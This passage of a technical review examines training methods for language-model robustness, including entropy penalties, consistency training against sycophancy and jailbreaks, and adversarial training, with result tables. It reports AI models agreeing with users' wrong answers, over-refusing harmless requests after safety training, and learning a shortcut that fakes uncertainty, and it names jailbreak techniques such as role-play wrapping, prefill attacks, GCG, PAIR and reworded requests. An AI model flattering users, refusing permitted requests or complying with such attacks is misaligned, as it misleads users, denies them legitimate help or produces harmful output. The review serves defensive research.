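where the sum runs over the perturbations in use and each has its own λ. The model gives every position in the passage a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. With 384 positions, the two entropies together can reach 2 ln 384, or 11.9. Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment asks for higher entropy only where predictions are unstable, but this loss asks for maximum entropy on every perturbed input.

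Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two standard language models at the time, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They chose each λ from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5. The table shows RoBERTa's results with all four perturbations in the loss. F1 measures how much the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Input | Human F1 | F1, ordinary training | F1, entropy term | Entropy, ordinary training | Entropy, entropy term |
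|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Function words deleted | 28.1 | 61.0 | 19.6 | 3.17 | 11.9 |
| Question deleted | 0.1 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 8.29 | 11.9 |
| Words shuffled | 10.8 | 29.3 | 9.7 | 2.76 | 11.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 87.3 | 34.8 | 1.45 | 11.9 |

The penalty raised entropy to its maximum on all four kinds of scrambled text and left it unchanged on ordinary text, with no loss of F1. BERT gave similar results except on shuffled sentences, where its entropy barely changed.

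The next table shows F1 on five question-answering datasets from other sources and on two adversarial versions of SQuAD, AddSent and AddOneSent, which add misleading sentences to the passages.

| Test set | BERT, ordinary | BERT, entropy term | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 27.3 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 14.4 |
| HotpotQA | 60.6 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| NaturalQuestions | 59.1 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 25.3 |
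| NewsQA | 55.8 | 55.3 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 57.9 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| AddSent | 50.8 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| AddOneSent | 62.1 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 71.4 |

No difference in favour of the entropy term exceeds the variation between training runs. RoBERTa's scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions fell by more than half.

#### Why the penalty did not help

A model trained with an uncertainty penalty can become less confident on scrambled text without using word order to find the answer. The method is based on the idea that a model must be using word order if scrambling the words lowers its confidence, but the drop shows only that word order affects the output as a whole. The model can learn to recognise scrambled text, give every position the same probability whenever it does, and otherwise read as before. This strategy satisfies both terms of the loss and would produce the unchanged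 results on ordinary SQuAD text.

The limited transfer between perturbations also fits this explanation, since a model that had learned to read more carefully should have become less certain about all perturbed inputs. Training BERT on deleted questions only raised its entropy on deleted function words from 3.43 to 3.69. Similar perturbations showed more transfer, with training on deleted function words raising entropy on shuffled words from 3.53 to 10.48.

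RoBERTa's drops in performance may come from the same shortcut. With sentence shuffling as the only perturbation, its F1 fell to 17.0 on shuffled SQuAD passages and to 17.5 on NaturalQuestions. The model may have treated the unfamiliar NaturalQuestions passages as shuffled. BERT never learned to recognise shuffled sentences, and it lost only 2.2 points on NaturalQuestions with the full loss. Shinoda and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest more generally that scrambled inputs are unnatural, so controlling the output on them does not necessarily help with natural text.

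Maximum entropy was also too strict a target for shuffled sentences, since people still scored 53.2 on them. The RCAD method for images has almost the same loss and did improve accuracy on ordinary test images, but it follows the model's gradient, which exaggerates the patterns the model relies on. Fixed edits such as shuffling don't target those patterns.

A system could still use the higher entropy to decline scrambled questions. On the new datasets, Shinoda and colleagues measured F1 but not whether the models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

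### UEGR: agreement between sub-models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Enhancement of the Generalization and Robustness of Language Models*, combined adversarial training with a penalty on disagreement. Their method, UEGR, has two stages. In the first, the model processes the text as follows:

1. A single gradient step changes the word embeddings in the direction that raises the loss.
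2. The perturbed input goes through the network m times. Each time, dropout switches off a different set of units, so that each pass uses a different sub-model.
3. The loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean input, the average cross-entropy of the m perturbed outputs, and λ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of those outputs.

In the second stage, the method uses each parameter's squared gradient to estimate its importance. It then updates only some of the parameters, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on importance.

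The divergence term in UEGR reduces disagreement between sub-models about the perturbed input x′. Unlike the consistency penalties for images, it never compares x with x′. If two sub-models both give a perturbed positive review a 0.95 probability of being negative, the divergence is zero. If one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05, the divergence is 0.49. The method relies on cross-entropy to correct errors that the sub-models share.

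Sun and colleagues report that UEGR improved generalisation and robustness more than existing methods across 13 public language datasets. Their theory does little to explain why the divergence term would help. They approximate the adversarial loss as the clean loss plus a penalty on the size of its gradient, but the same approximation would apply to one-step adversarial training without the divergence term. The derivation also treats the different dropout patterns as nearly identical, in which case the sub-models' predictions would barely differ.

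The argument for the second stage has a similar gap. Sun and colleagues want to update the most important parameters and avoid unnecessary changes to the rest, but their printed formula gives the most important parameters the lowest chance of an update, so it probably lacks a minus sign. The method also divides each selected gradient by its chance of selection. A parameter with a 10% chance gets an update ten times as large when it is selected, so the selection adds noise to training without making the average update smaller.

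### Consistency training for chat models

In chat models, the perturbation is often extra text that should not affect the answer. A user may add "I think the answer is B" to a factual question, and a sycophantic model then agrees even if B is wrong. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in role-play or another disguise to get an answer the model would refuse if asked plainly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures of consistency and train the model to respond to a prompt with the extra text as it does without it.

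The output version, which comes from earlier work on biased reasoning, has two steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, and the training set stores its reply.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning, with cross-entropy on each token, trains the model to give that same reply to the wrapped prompt.

The activation version compares the model's internal state instead. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector for each token, called an activation. The penalty is the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean prompt, averaged over all layers. It covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

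Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work by copying the clean activations into a small model while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. When they copied activations at a single layer, it did so only 65% of the time.

Both versions treat the clean side as a fixed target, as virtual adversarial training does. Consistency training preserves bad responses as well as good ones, so Irpan and colleagues used only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one.

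#### Sycophancy, jailbreaks and refusals

The table shows percentages for two Google models, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last two rows show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

| Measure | Gemma 3 27B, before | Output version | Activation version | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | Output version | Activation version |
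|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| MMLU accuracy | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | 55.5 | 18.4 | 38.7 | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
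| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but the output version was much better at stopping jailbreaks. With Gemini, it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The drop on XSTest, from 89.5% to 77.9%, is less certain because it corresponds to only ten of the test's 86 requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce such refusals, but they didn't test this.

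Direct preference optimisation, a simpler baseline, trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, here the model's replies to the clean and the wrapped prompt. On Gemini, it stopped jailbreaks about as well as the output version, but the model then answered only 63.8% of the WildJailbreak requests. It also made Gemini more sycophantic, although it was the best method against sycophancy in the smallest model.

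#### Behaviour and uncertainty

Consistency training matches a model's behaviour on wrapped prompts to its behaviour on clean ones, but does not penalise uncertainty directly. Neither version has a term for entropy or calibration, so a model that is overconfident on clean prompts can remain just as overconfident on wrapped ones. Irpan and colleagues did not measure whether the trained models' confidence predicted their errors.

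The output version is related to the KL penalties used for images. Let p and p′ be the model's output distributions on the clean and wrapped prompts. With many replies sampled from p, the average cross-entropy on the wrapped prompt equals KL(p‖p′) plus a constant, so training would preserve the full range of replies. With only one stored reply, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model always gives that reply. Irpan and colleagues did not measure variety, but from reading examples they noticed that the output version led to less varied refusals than the activation version, and they suggest that it may lower the entropy of the replies.

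### Training on the model's own replies

Stored replies have another drawback, because the model learns from text that it might no longer write. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, generate new replies at every training step. The model replies to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model then computes how probable each token of that reply would have been after the clean prompt. Training lowers the average of

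log p′(token) − log p(token)

where p′ is the current model's probability given the wrapped prompt and p is the frozen copy's probability given the clean one. On average, this is KL(p′‖p), the reverse of the direction in the output version.

As with images, KL(p′‖p) penalises false confidence less than KL(p‖p′) does. If a model is undecided between answers B and C, and a user's claim that "the answer is C" raises the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.98, KL(p′‖p) is 0.60 and KL(p‖p′) is 1.27. However, on-policy training, which uses KL(p′‖p), has the advantage of correcting the replies that the model currently gives.

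Across three models, on-policy training reduced how often they adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while fine-tuning on stored replies reduced it to 11.2%. The questions were new but came from the same subjects and had the same format as the training questions.

For jailbreaks, both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on new harmful requests. Success against fixed attacks can be misleading, as it was for images when gradients were hidden, so Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. On-policy training stopped about 99% of these adaptive attacks. The paper's figures for fine-tuning on stored replies conflict. The abstract gives the defence's success rate as 87%, the introduction says the attacker succeeded on 87% of the harmful requests, and the results section implies that the defence stopped about 95% of attacks.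 The 95% figure is the most plausible, because the results section gives attack success rates of 12% and 4% for two of the models and describes the third model's rate as roughly equal under both methods. On-policy training would then be better by about four percentage points.

A stricter test of generalisation used safety facts, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to children under two. The frozen copy's instructions included the relevant fact, while the model in training received only the user's question. The test questions came from different areas of safety than the training questions. On-policy training produced appropriate warnings more often than fine-tuning on stored replies in two of the three models, and about as often in the third. Llama 3.1 8B's score for handling harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

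On-policy training damaged general abilities less than training on stored replies did. After sycophancy training on stored replies, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on tests of science questions, instruction-following and mathematics, compared with at most about 7 points after on-policy training. Jailbreak training on stored replies reduced the same model's accuracy to below 10% on all three tests. On-policy training takes more computation because it generates and scores new replies at every step.

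### Matching at other layers

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied consistency training to two other parts of the network. One version matches the outputs inside each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. The other matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. On one sycophancy test, averaged over five models, matching attention weights removed about 98% of the influence of users' wrong suggestions, and matching MLP outputs removed about 81%.

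They also tested whether training against one problem helps with others. All results in the table are for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better in every column. The sycophancy column shows how much a user's wrong suggestion influences the model, relative to the untrained model. The frustration column gives an average score from 0 to 10 for how frustrated the model's text sounds after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The last column shows how much the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises under a prefill attack, which starts the model's reply with words such as "Yes, absolutely".

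| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, MLP version | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, output version | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, output version | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Jailbreak training more than halved sycophancy and nearly eliminated the frustrated text, although the training data contained neither. However, frustration training raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues explain that frustration training teaches the model to stay calm and keep answering under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. They also cite an earlier finding that consistency training can reinforce misbehaviour a model already has.

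Jailbreak training did not help on its own test, where the success rate went from 49% to 51%. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the output version cut jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% for a model of the same size and family. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the success rates before training also differ, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the details of training and testing.

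The prefill column is also less encouraging than it looks. The measure subtracts the share of harmful requests that the model answers without the attack, so it can fall just because that share has risen. This may explain part of the improvement after frustration training.

Transfer to similar problems was stronger. Biographical facts in a prompt can lead a model to adopt the persona of a harmful historical figure. Gautam and colleagues trained on facts about Hitler and tested 44 personas, 43 of them new. Both the output and MLP versions stopped the model from adopting any of the personas, but the MLP version also worsened its responses for harmless personas. The best place to match therefore depends on the problem. Matching activations on the shared part of the prompt can remove the effect of a misleading hint, but for frustration, which develops over many replies, all three internal versions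 made the problem worse.

### Coverage of the training data

A model can resist a carefully optimised attack and still answer a harmful request after someone puts it in the past tense or translates it. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coverage of the data. Adversarial training searches for the worst change near each training prompt, but a reworded request may not be near any of them, so improving that search would not fix the problem.

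Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training, therefore generates more varied prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to generate prompts that might have led to a given harmful reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then searched for harmful changes to the embeddings of these prompts and trained that model to refuse.

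The loss also includes a weighted KL divergence between the model and its original version on ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful. The KL term in TRADES instead compares predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

The table gives the percentage of 100 new harmful behaviours on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. GCG uses gradients to find a string of text to add to the prompt, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and best-of-N tries many random variations of the request. The inpainting attack generates prompts with a diffusion model.

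| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding attacks only (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Embedding and text attacks (MixAT) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

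"Any attack" also counts a fifth attack, which repeats the original request and rarely succeeded after training. By that measure, the attack success rate fell from 77% with the next-best defence to 36% with the full method. With the larger Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from 75% to 18%. Both parts of the method contribute, since generated prompts alone did little against best-of-N and embedding attacks alone did little against inpainting.

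Nearly all of the gain comes from the inpainting attack, which uses the same technique as the training prompts, although the harmful behaviours in the test were new. On the other four attacks combined, the success rate must lie between 13% and 17% for CAT and between 8% and 18% for the full method, so neither is clearly better. The main results also leave out the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the method.

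Other experiments support the coverage argument more directly. The success rate of inpainting attacks fell from 54% to 22% as the number of generated prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16. Prompt quality also mattered. At equal helpfulness, the model resisted 78% of inpainting attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts and 39% after training on the 16 least effective, so the gain does not come only from having more data.

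Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value and the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts is at most ε, the two worst-case risks differ by at most 2Mε. But this bound applies to the generator's full output, and the method trains on only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 prompts. The distribution of those selected prompts may be far from that of real prompts, so the bound does not cover the training set.

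Alongside this improvement, Llama became less helpful. It answered 46.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 66.0% and the same as with CAT. Its accuracy on MMLU did not change.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) examines whether improving resistance to attacks also improves results on unfamiliar data. Without training any models, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each input before answering. One strategy was designed to remove adversarial edits, and another to make unfamiliar text resemble familiar examples. They tested both on product reviews, medical diagnosis and two sets of adversarial text.

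The relationship between the two kinds of robustness was neutral for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral 8x7B. This is weak evidence of a real difference between the models. Each result is the slope of a line through a few accuracy scores, rescaled so that the worst strategy on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. For Llama 2 13B on medical diagnosis, the worst and best strategies scored 16.0% and 21.8% on 100 cases, so a difference of about six answers becomes the full range from 0 to 1.

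One of the scores behind the neutral result may also be a misprint. With one strategy, Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 60.0% on medical diagnosis but a recall of 16.0%, while accuracy and recall are identical in every other result for that dataset. Its accuracy with the other strategies was at most 14.0%. If the 60.0% was used to calculate the slope, it could have changed the result considerably. Yang and colleagues caution that a poor result on a single benchmark strongly affected their conclusion for Llama 2 13B.
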